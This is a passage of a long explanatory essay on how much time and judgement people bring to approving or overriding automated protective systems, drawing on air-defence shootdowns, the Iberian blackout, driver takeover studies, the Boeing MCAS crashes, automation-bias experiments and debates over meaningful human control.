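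One compromise is to require human approval for shots at aircraft, which may have people aboard, and allow automatic fire at ballistic missiles, which carry no one. Hawley's early studies lend this some support, because they found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. However, the compromise depends on correct classification, which failed in 2003. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles, so the rule would not have saved either crew.

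Some improvements would not slow crews down. If the tactical director in the F-18 case had known which mode his batteries were in, he could have kept the launchers on standby while he checked the track. Such knowledge is the first of Bode and Watts's conditions, and crews can meet it before an attack begins. The Tornado case is harder because the battery's crew believed a missile was coming for their own radar. A longer check might have saved the two men in the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, the delay could have killed the battery's crew.

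## How fast can a person notice, decide and act?

To stop a protective system, or to do something it has failed to do, a person has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. The response then needs time to take effect. Intervention succeeds only if

T_notice + T_understand + T_decide + T_act + T_effect ≤ B,

where B is the time budget. The stages can overlap, since a driver may start braking before working out why the car ahead has stopped. People can also skip one. The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 decided and acted without understanding that the batteries were in automatic mode.

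For automated cars, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, uses a similar calculation. It subtracts the time a driver needs from the time the car allows and calls the difference the "takeover buffer". If the buffer is negative, the driver has to act before being ready. The calculation stops at the driver's first deliberate movement, so the buffer must also cover T_effect, which is longer on a wet road.

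### Twenty-seven seconds in Iberia

In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large trip, near Granada. Operators probably had less time than that to prevent it. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the expert panel, said the voltage had passed 440 kV after the third incident and called this "more or less the point of no return", according to Eurasia Review's *Iberian Blackout Was ‘First Of Its Kind’, EU Expert Panel Concludes*. If he meant the third group of large trips, at 12:33:17 to 12:33:18, the operators had 20 or 21 seconds. For the first 19 seconds, the Granada trip was the only large one they could have seen, and the main-grid voltage there had still been within limits.

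Suppose an operator notices an alarm in 3 seconds, takes 8 to recognise that rising voltage is the cause, 4 to choose a shunt reactor and 5 to send the command, and the reactor's breaker takes 1 second to close. Connecting a single reactor would then take 21 seconds, and these invented times are fairly optimistic. The operator would probably have needed to connect several reactors, in the right places.

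The operators' actual pace that day was similar. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US power research institute EPRI, describes ten minutes in which they switched off 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link, an average of one action every 25 seconds. At that pace, 27 seconds is enough for about one action. But the operators may not have been working as fast as they could, and several people may have been switching at once, so the average doesn't show how fast one person can act.

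Faster switching also makes it harder to check the effect of each action. According to EPRI, operators commonly pause between actions to do this, partly because transformers and customers' equipment on local networks respond late. Control rooms also use software that calculates which possible next failure would be dangerous, typically every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. If it runs every five minutes, a scheduled run has a 9% chance of starting within any given 27 seconds. An operator or an event on the grid can trigger an extra run, but several quick switching actions can still make the last result out of date.

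The time available to act looks much longer if it is measured from earlier events. The final rise in voltage began at 12:32:00, 78 seconds before the end of the third group of trips. ENTSO-E dates the first significant voltage variations that day to 10:30, two hours before the blackout, and EPRI says some customers' overvoltage protection disconnected them around that time. EPRI argues that operators in other countries would typically have responded by starting fast hydroelectric units, which help steady the voltage.

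Two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's work and have an interest in who is blamed. Warnings are also easier to recognise after a blackout. Spanish operators had seen high voltages on earlier days without a collapse, and EPRI notes that such experience can make people less sensitive to limit violations. Whether the operators had 20 seconds or two hours to respond therefore depends on which sign they could reasonably have treated as the first warning.

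### How quickly drivers take back control

Driving is one of the best-measured cases of people taking over from a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies that timed drivers from a request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies involved 4,556 people and gave 520 average times, one for each experimental condition.

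These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures variation between the averages for different conditions, not between individual drivers. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Drivers generally responded more slowly when they had more time available. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who had 3 seconds to respond took 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had 7 seconds took 3.04. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. The 2.72-second figure therefore doesn't measure how fast people can respond or how long they need to respond well.

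Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the average changes with the circumstances. In their baseline, the driver does not have to watch the road and is doing something visual, such as watching a film, without holding a device. An audible request then warns of an urgent hazard, and there is no other traffic to consider. Each of the other rows shows the effect of changing one of these conditions.

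| Condition | Estimated average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 seconds |
| Driver is supposed to monitor the road | 1.62 seconds |
| Other road users affect the decision | 2.58 seconds |
| Request is not audible | 2.66 seconds |
| Driver is holding a device | 2.71 seconds |
| Situation is not urgent | 3.43 seconds |

Accidents depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average. Response times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a few very slow ones. In 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. If the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

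mean / median = e^(σ²/2),

which gives σ ≈ 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 40% of drivers would then take longer than the mean, 1 in 15 would take more than 5 seconds and 1 in 100 more than 7.4 seconds.

This estimate is rough because it assumes that individual drivers follow one smooth curve, and a driver who has fallen asleep does not. The reported averages also leave out people who never reacted. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show what time budget would be safe, but they summarise narrower reviews that do suggest figures. One concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that 10 seconds seemed adequate.

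Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone, so times in real cars may be shorter. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These were presumably test drivers who expected to intervene, so a commuter looking at a phone might be considerably slower.

### Moving before understanding

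A driver's hands can return to the wheel before the driver knows what is happening. Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish physical readiness from conscious control. They cite two studies in which the traffic situation hardly affected how quickly drivers became physically ready, perhaps because grabbing the wheel is largely a reflex. Understanding the situation involves seeing what is there, working out what it means and predicting what will happen next, so it should take longer on a crowded road than on an empty one.

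Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so many count a driver as in control once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10%. This excludes a hand resting on the wheel, but it includes a driver who steers the wrong way. Some of the studies Zhang and colleagues reviewed found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded fast but hazardously, braking or steering severely. A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of danger.

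Judging a grid operator by how soon the first switch moved would create the same problem. An operator could connect the wrong line within three seconds and raise the voltage further.

### What experiments miss about rare emergencies

People in an experiment expect something to happen. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled, drivers took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, and about one second faster the second time they had to. Someone facing the first real emergency of their career has neither advantage.

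People watching for rare signals tend to miss more of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Zhang and colleagues could not include how long the car had been driving itself, because many papers did not report it. Only 34 of their 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request, so the evidence mostly concerns people whom a machine has just prompted to act. When researchers directly compared drivers with and without a request, those without one took about 0.6 seconds longer on average.

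Sometimes the person does not respond at all. Breaking Defense, a military news site, describes a fatal crash in which a Tesla's driver-assistance software apparently could not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky. The car did not brake, and neither did the driver, who had made a habit of taking his hands off the wheel. Such a case adds nothing to an average response time. The chance of success is

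P(success) = P(notice) × P(response within B, given notice).

If a watcher notices 80% of emergencies and responds in time to 95% of those, the watcher succeeds 76% of the time. The same watcher could look far more reliable in an experiment that sounds an alarm every time and reports results only for people who respond.

In other emergencies, people notice the problem immediately but misunderstand it. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the airspeed indicators froze and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Several alarms sounded and the crew could not work out what had happened, according to Breaking Defense. The junior pilot kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. The fall lasted minutes, so a quicker first reaction would not have solved the problem.

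Driving experiments rarely include this kind of ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues mention a predictive model built on six simulator experiments. In all six, two crashed vehicles blocked the driver's lane. A driver who looks up can see the obstacle and has few possible responses. An operator looking at conflicting instruments may first have to work out which one is wrong, and trials with blocked lanes don't measure how long that takes.

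### The response that Boeing assumed

Designers sometimes assume that people will respond quickly when they assess how dangerous a fault would be. Boeing did this with the 737 MAX, which had an automatic system called MCAS to improve its handling. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. Pilots could counter this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds after they released the switches.

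Sensor errors activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people respectively. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that Boeing had assumed pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance also used the phrase "immediate action", and Boeing made these assumptions for all its models.

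Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On the real flights, the sensor error also made the captain's control column shake continuously and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to recognise the stabiliser problem among several others, which the simulator tests had not required of pilots.

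By the measure of a driving study, the accident crews were not slow to react. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 9 seconds, and about 3 seconds after it stopped, the captain partly reversed the movement. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 such movements in six minutes and countered nearly all of them, but did not fully counter the last few. A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew flew on and landed.

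The Ethiopian crew also seem to have used the cutout switches. But disconnecting the motor did not undo the existing tilt, so they still had to pull on the control column to keep the aircraft level. The flight data suggest that they reconnected the motor about 32 seconds before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew's use of the switches was the right action, but it came too late or was too incomplete to work.

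Boeing expected pilots to act in time, so it classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification determined which safety requirements the system had to meet. Flight Safety Foundation reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". A mistaken estimate of how fast people respond can therefore weaken the design of an automated system as well as the human backup.

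The NTSB issued its report before the accident investigations had finished, relying on their preliminary findings. It made seven recommendations to the FAA and called for better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond. A more realistic test would at least include every alarm set off by the fault being tested. It should also consider the slowest plausible crew, since a test based on the average response time would leave many crews without enough time.

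### Designing so that nobody has to hurry

Nuclear engineers often take a more cautious approach and design plants so that automatic systems keep the reactor safe for a set period after a fault without operator action. This grace period increases B, giving operators time to compare instruments, consult a procedure and correct a first mistake. It also moves some of the burden from people to the automatic systems, which must work and act on the right signal.

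EPRI recommends running a power grid far enough from its limits that people have time to identify a problem and correct it. It warns that modern grids may give fewer early signs of failure, and compares them to a pipe that breaks before it leaks. The Italian blackout of 2003 unfolded over minutes, according to Eurasia Review, whereas the Iberian one took seconds. A margin that gives operators enough time in a slow failure may be too small in a fast one.

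For cars, Zhang and colleagues suggest longer-range sensors or communication between vehicles instead of ever more elaborate warnings. They do not think designers should aim for the shortest possible takeover time. But a warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues cite a study that found drivers could mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they then ignore it. Beyond a certain point, extra time also does little to improve safety. Designers have to allow enough time for a slow but attentive person while still giving that person a visible reason to act.

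### Is five seconds enough to review a lethal decision?

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a proposal from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik argues that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships when the decision is not time-critical. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it. Armed forces could also require more time, for example where there are many civilians.

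The five-second figure comes from several kinds of evidence. Viteznik writes that in studies of drivers taking over from automated cars, people needed at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of their surroundings. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, with diminishing returns after that. For an upper bound, she cites research on combat identification, in which position updates about ten seconds late made identification significantly worse.

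The driver research gives reasonable support for the lower bound. If drivers need 2.72 seconds on average just to begin steering or braking, a person who approves an attack after one second has probably not assessed it. But the research does not show that five seconds is enough. By the rough estimate above, 1 in 15 drivers would not have begun to steer or brake after five seconds, and the reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise suggest that a distracted driver needs 7 to 10 seconds to avoid a visible obstacle.

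The upper bound is weaker because it measures the age of the information, not the length of the review. A position that is ten seconds old may mislead an operator because the target has moved, but a ten-second review does not make the information ten seconds old if the screen keeps updating. The risk of waiting is that the target may escape or attack first, which depends on the situation. A ship that is an hour away allows a much longer review than one that is about to fire.

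Viteznik also cites the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado, where she says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. She acknowledges that five seconds might not have prevented the shootdown. The rule might not have applied anyway, because the crew believed they were firing at an incoming missile and the proposal exempts such interceptions. She also says some existing air-defence systems already give supervisors a few seconds, but she puts those windows in the low single digits, so some would be shorter than her minimum.

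A person in a control room has to check different things than a driver does. Viteznik describes an intelligence officer on a destroyer whose screen shows 94% confidence that a vessel is hostile. The officer would need to know whether the detected radio signal came from the vessel in the satellite image, and whether the system's training data included that type of ship from that angle. An adult reads about four words a second, so in five seconds the officer could read about 20 words, with no time left to open another source or ask a colleague.

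A five-second rule could still help identify approvals that are too fast to count as human judgement, but treating every slower approval as a real review would go well beyond the evidence. To set a minimum for a particular weapon, the armed forces could time its operators on realistic cases, including some in which the machine's recommendation is wrong, and record how long they take to find the error and how often they miss it.

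## Does human approval or supervision improve the outcome?

Even a person with enough time to respond may respond badly. Suppose a machine proposes an action and waits for someone to approve it. The reviewer may block a wrong action, but may also block a right one. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer blocks, and a the share of right proposals that the reviewer blocks. Approval reduces the total harm when

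e·c·H_wrong > (1 − e)·a·H_blocked + D,

where H_wrong is the harm from a wrong action, H_blocked is the harm from blocking a right one, and D is the average harm caused by waiting.

Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong, and a careful reviewer blocks 90% of those and 2% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the reviewer blocks 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 198 of the 9,900 right ones, so errors rise from 100 to 208. Even if the delay does no harm, requiring approval reduces total harm only if a wrong action is more than 2.2 times as harmful as blocking a right one. That may well be true of a missile launch, but it is less clear for a circuit breaker.

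### How often people follow wrong advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine. The experiments below mostly measure errors of commission.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in partly obscured images. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

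Participants switched their answers in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from AI, people with moderate familiarity with AI were the most likely to switch, with an estimated chance of 29%, compared with 19% for the least familiar and 22% for the most familiar. The advice was often right, so switching was not always a mistake. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

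Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

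Military training may explain the gap, but the comparison cannot prove it, because the cadets volunteered and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while that description made almost no difference to the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. If the AI was right in about half the trials, people would have rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The 45% seems to include people who had already chosen the right answer, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switched their answer.

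Rejecting advice can also take more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen in a control room could create the same problem if it required one click to approve but a written explanation to reject.

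### Does time pressure make people rely on the machine more?

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with AI estimates at least two weeks later. In each session, they had limited time for half the images. The AI estimates improved their performance overall and reduced the damage from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led an expert to change a correct first answer.

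Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though a study of 28 people could miss a modest increase. It did make them worse, in that the final estimates were further from the truth. The experts also moved closer to the AI's advice. A common measure of this is the weight of advice,

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

If an expert's first estimate is 40%, the AI's estimate is 60% and the expert settles on 50%, then w, the weight given to the AI's estimate, is 0.5. Moving halfway is not necessarily a bias, because averaging two equally accurate estimates with independent errors reduces the typical error by about 30%. But an expert in a hurry may give a bad estimate the same weight as a good one. Many protective decisions also allow no compromise, such as whether a breaker should be open or closed.

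Researchers disagree about whether time pressure consistently makes people rely more on machines. Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed, since some studies found more reliance and others found less. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers using AI tools, calls the evidence for greater reliance robust. It gave 20 people one hour for a programming task and another 20 people four hours, and used the expected difference between the groups to check its measure of reliance. Because this design assumes that time pressure increases reliance, the study is weak evidence for that effect.

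The aircraft experiment used time limits of seconds, but it did not isolate the effect of time. Its harder rounds could combine a shorter time limit with a more obscured image. Switching was about 3 percentage points higher in these rounds, and either change could be responsible.

Some time pressure comes from the danger itself and some from management. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, call these inherent and induced scarcity of time. A nuclear missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, whatever the defenders do. An AI system might detect the launch sooner, but if checking the AI took longer than the time it saved, people would have less time to decide than before. Induced scarcity is easier to fix because managers can, for example, remove a quota they set for approvals.

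### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compares them using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
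|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Adding AI therefore tends to help people with tasks they already do, but a human approver tends to worsen the result when the machine already does the task better. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

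For example, in one of the pooled studies, AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and people using the AI's advice with 69%. With photographs of birds, AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Designers often add explanations and confidence levels to an AI's output to help people decide when to trust it, but these made no significant difference on average.

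The results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may not represent real workplaces. Still, a relay compares a voltage with its limit faster and more consistently than a person could, so a person who second-guessed that comparison would probably do harm. The same person might do much better at judging conditions the relay doesn't measure.

That suggests dividing the work instead of having a person review all of it. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

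### How close are these experiments to a control room?

Direct evidence from grid operators is scarce. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) says AI decision support in grid control rooms is "still in its infancy". It describes GridOptions, one of the first such tools in use, which gives operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. Choosing between plans may encourage more thought than approving a single one, but GridOptions is a planning aid and doesn't protect equipment within seconds.

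Of the tasks above, identifying aircraft is most like air defence and checking an alarm, because participants had seconds to make a yes-or-no judgement from incomplete evidence. The pathology study is also similar because trained people did a version of their own work. Spotting fake hotel reviews has little in common with air defence or checking an alarm, and a programmer with an hour available faces a different kind of time pressure from an operator during a cascade.

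Even the closest tasks lack important features of a real emergency. The images did not change while participants thought, whereas the voltage in Spain kept rising. Participants in the aircraft study also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, but an operator who sees the machine's recommendation first may never form an independent view.

The machine's error rate in the aircraft study was also unrealistic, because a protective system in service is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A real operator might therefore be less likely to catch a rare mistake than the study suggests.

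Real operators may show less automation bias than many study participants because they have expertise and a reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work. Several of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the measured bias comes from a lack of incentive to check. But a workplace that rewards speed over checking would also give experts an incentive to approve quickly.

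### When is human control meaningful?

A system can produce good results on average without being under human control. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against acting, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct be traceable to at least one designer or operator who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

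If an operator who approves every alert within a few seconds would have done so regardless of the circumstances, the outcome is the same as if nobody were there. The system may still track human reasons, but only those its designers built into the rule. For example, a fire-suppression system that checks whether a room is empty would respond to the most important reason not to release the gas, that someone is inside, with or without an approver. Without that check, the system could release the gas into an occupied room, and an operator who never looked at the room would not prevent it.

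Responsibility also cannot be traced to this operator, because someone who has not examined an alert cannot understand the particular action. It might be traced to an engineer who chose the limit and knew what it would do. If no such person exists, having an operator press the button does not make responsibility traceable to anyone.

Approving every alert does not prove that an operator fails to check them. If 1 alert in 1,000 is false, there is about a 37% chance that 1,000 alerts in a row are all genuine, in which case the operator would be right to approve them all. Judging the operator requires knowing whether they would have refused a false alert.

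The best-known allegation of such rapid approval comes from the war in Gaza. Amoroso and colleagues cite reports by the magazines +972 and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. One source said personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target. Another described pressure to approve more targets. But Kahn and colleagues say the early reports of decisions within seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, the more important human decision was the commanders' choice of how much error to tolerate.

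Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, argues that people can keep control of a weapon without supervising each action. Weapons without live supervision can be permissible, in his view, if the people who deploy them set the targets and the limits of use beforehand. Such a weapon carries out their will, and they remain responsible for the result. He also argues that some definitions of meaningful human control amount to a ban on autonomous weapons because they require live supervision, which these weapons lack.

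He imagines setting a thermostat in the morning, being unable to change it later, and forgetting that a visitor has a medical condition and needs a warm room. The thermostat does not respond to the visitor's need, but he thinks that it is still under his control and that the failure is his own. By this reasoning, the people who set up and maintained the gate at Cleveland Dam would be at fault. Under the tracking condition, there would instead be a failure of control, because the gate did not respond to people in the river.

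The two views disagree more about what control means than about who should answer for the accident. Wood's view fits ordinary protective equipment well, since nobody approves each trip of a household breaker and few people would call the breaker uncontrolled. It is less convincing where the people who set the limits cannot foresee the situations the system will meet. Wood also assumes that governments and companies act in good faith and try to follow the law.

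### Can an approval rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that prescribe human oversight. Most concern decisions about individuals, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Green concludes that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. As a result, Green argues, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto junior staff.

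A judge usually has far longer to decide than a grid operator, so the problem could be worse in a control room. The comparison is imperfect because an operator can often check a reading against another instrument, while nobody can check a prediction about a defendant on the spot. Green also does not want to leave decisions to machines alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm, provide evidence that any human oversight works, and use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

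Review can fail in similar ways without AI. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes Microsoft's "digital escort" program, which ProPublica reported on in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems. To comply with Pentagon rules, US-based escorts entered the changes for them. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand the changes. The three peer reviews of Optus's firewall upgrade also missed a mistake.

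The case for approval is that people and machines tend to make different mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues cite research in which small changes to an input fool an AI system but would not fool a person, and they want people to serve as a fail-safe against such errors. The Cipher Brief article is sceptical of many approval steps but accepts that reviewers catch some obvious errors that AI misses and that their corrections can improve the system. A reviewer can also notice when the system faces a situation its designers never considered, which testing on familiar cases would not reveal.

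A person can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. As with the Patriot shootdowns, one case cannot show how often a crew's judgement helps.

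Supporters also value human approval because it leaves somebody accountable. This works if the approver had the time, information and authority to refuse. Otherwise, holding the operator accountable can discourage refusal. Amoroso and colleagues note that an operator who overrides the machine may be blamed if the override goes wrong, whereas one who accepts bad advice can blame the machine. An operator worried about their career might therefore approve even a doubtful alert.

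### When live approval helps

Live approval is most useful when the reviewer can quickly get information the machine lacks and a delay does little harm. At Cleveland Dam, someone with a camera view of the channel could have refused to open the gate while people were below it. A person who can see into an engine room could hold back a carbon dioxide release, although the delay might let a fire grow. In both cases the check is simple and a wrong action can kill. The system would also have to physically block the action until the reviewer approved it, because an error in the gate's controls could bypass a screen prompt.

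When a reviewer sees the same reading as the machine and cannot test it, requiring approval adds only delay. A grid operator asked to confirm that a voltage had passed its limit would do no better than the relay, and equipment might be damaged during the wait. Even with competent reviewers, a queue of requests can cause delay, as it probably did for Waymo's remote workers in San Francisco.

When other people have effectively settled the outcome but an organisation treats the reviewer's click as the decision, the approval step hides who decided. Those people might have chosen the limit, demanded a certain number of approvals an hour or penalised refusals. Investigators can ask whether the reviewer had ever refused a proposal, what happened afterwards, and who had the power to change the limit. If they investigate only the reviewer, the organisation may replace that person and keep the setting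 that caused the harm.

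## What limits can people set on automatic action in advance?

A power relay or a missile battery may finish acting before anyone could approve the action, but people can decide in advance when the system may act, how much it may do and when it must stop. Each of these bounds is an authority limit. The trip setting of a household breaker is a simple example, and systems that can cut off a whole city usually need several more limits.

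### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders sign an "advance control directive" before a military system operates at a speed people cannot follow. The directive would authorise the machine's future actions while there is still time to think and consult experts. Devitt takes the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives about the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

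To write a directive, the commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and operations staff. They would slow down the simulation of a fast system, such as a cyber defence, to examine each decision, and speed up that of a slow one, such as an ocean surveillance craft, to keep their attention from drifting. The group would then set the machine's options and the conditions that trigger them. Devitt suggests nine items for the directive, including the conditions the machine can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's tolerance for risk, safety procedures, and records for later review. The planning also has to cover what the machine will not do, since failing to act can also lead to deaths.

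Limits set in advance can fail because nobody foresees every situation. Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence on advance care directives is discouraging. The directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but many studies find no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Illness near the end of life changes quickly, and even long conversations with doctors rarely cover what then happens. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement, and that people can restrict it to functions they can plan for.

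That reply is only partly convincing. Even if a spillway gate could make only three movements, anyone might be standing in the river when it moved. A machine that cannot depart from its instructions will also carry out bad ones. However, some limits require less foresight than others. Somebody has to imagine a particular kind of flood before writing an instruction to open the gate in it, but a limit on how fast the gate may ever open reduces the danger even if the cause is a programming error that nobody imagined.

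### Three sensors and a vote

A single faulty sensor can trip a healthy power plant. With two sensors, designers have to choose which error to reduce, as in the earlier example of two relays.

With three sensors, the system can act when any two agree. Suppose each gives a false alarm with probability q, independently of the others. A false trip then requires exactly two false alarms, which can happen in three ways, or three at once:

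3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

With q = 0.01, the result is about 0.0003, or 1 false trip in 3,400 harmless disturbances, compared with 1 in 100 for a single sensor. The same formula applies to missed trips, because the vote misses a real danger only if at least two sensors miss it. Voting therefore reduces both kinds of error, which neither arrangement of two relays could do.

The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose 5% of each sensor's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a faulty power supply, that affects all three. That cause alone produces a false trip with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is more than all the independent errors combined. Adding a fourth or fifth sensor on the same power supply would not help, but using separate supplies, different manufacturers and different maintenance crews might.

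Voting adds two sensors to buy and maintain. While a technician has one of the three out of service, the remaining two again involve a trade-off between false and missed trips. Voting also cannot correct for measuring the wrong thing. Three accurate sensors on the 220-kilovolt side of the Granada transformer would presumably still have tripped it, and three accurate gauges in the reservoir at Cleveland Dam would not have detected anyone downstream.

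### Delays and separate limits for on and off

A delay keeps a system from acting on a brief disturbance, and a longer one can also give people time to object. Some Airbus A350 airliners can descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure. According to *C.5.9 ATM Consideration*, a document from the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA), the system first alerts the crew. If they do not react within 15 seconds, it engages the autopilot and starts a rapid descent towards an altitude with enough oxygen.

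This system acts unless the pilots respond within 15 seconds, so it still works if they are unconscious. If it needed their approval, it would fail in that case. But a 15-second window would be far too long for the grid fault in the earlier example, which had to be cleared within 150 milliseconds. Any delay uses up some of the time available to act, which is why PG&E shortened the delays on its power lines.

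A system that switches on and off at the same limit may also switch back and forth. Suppose an automatic reactor connects when the grid voltage passes 425 kilovolts, and lowers it by 4. If the reactor disconnects as soon as the voltage falls below 425, the voltage rises again and the reactor has to reconnect. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower limit for switching off, so that

L_on − L_off > Δ,

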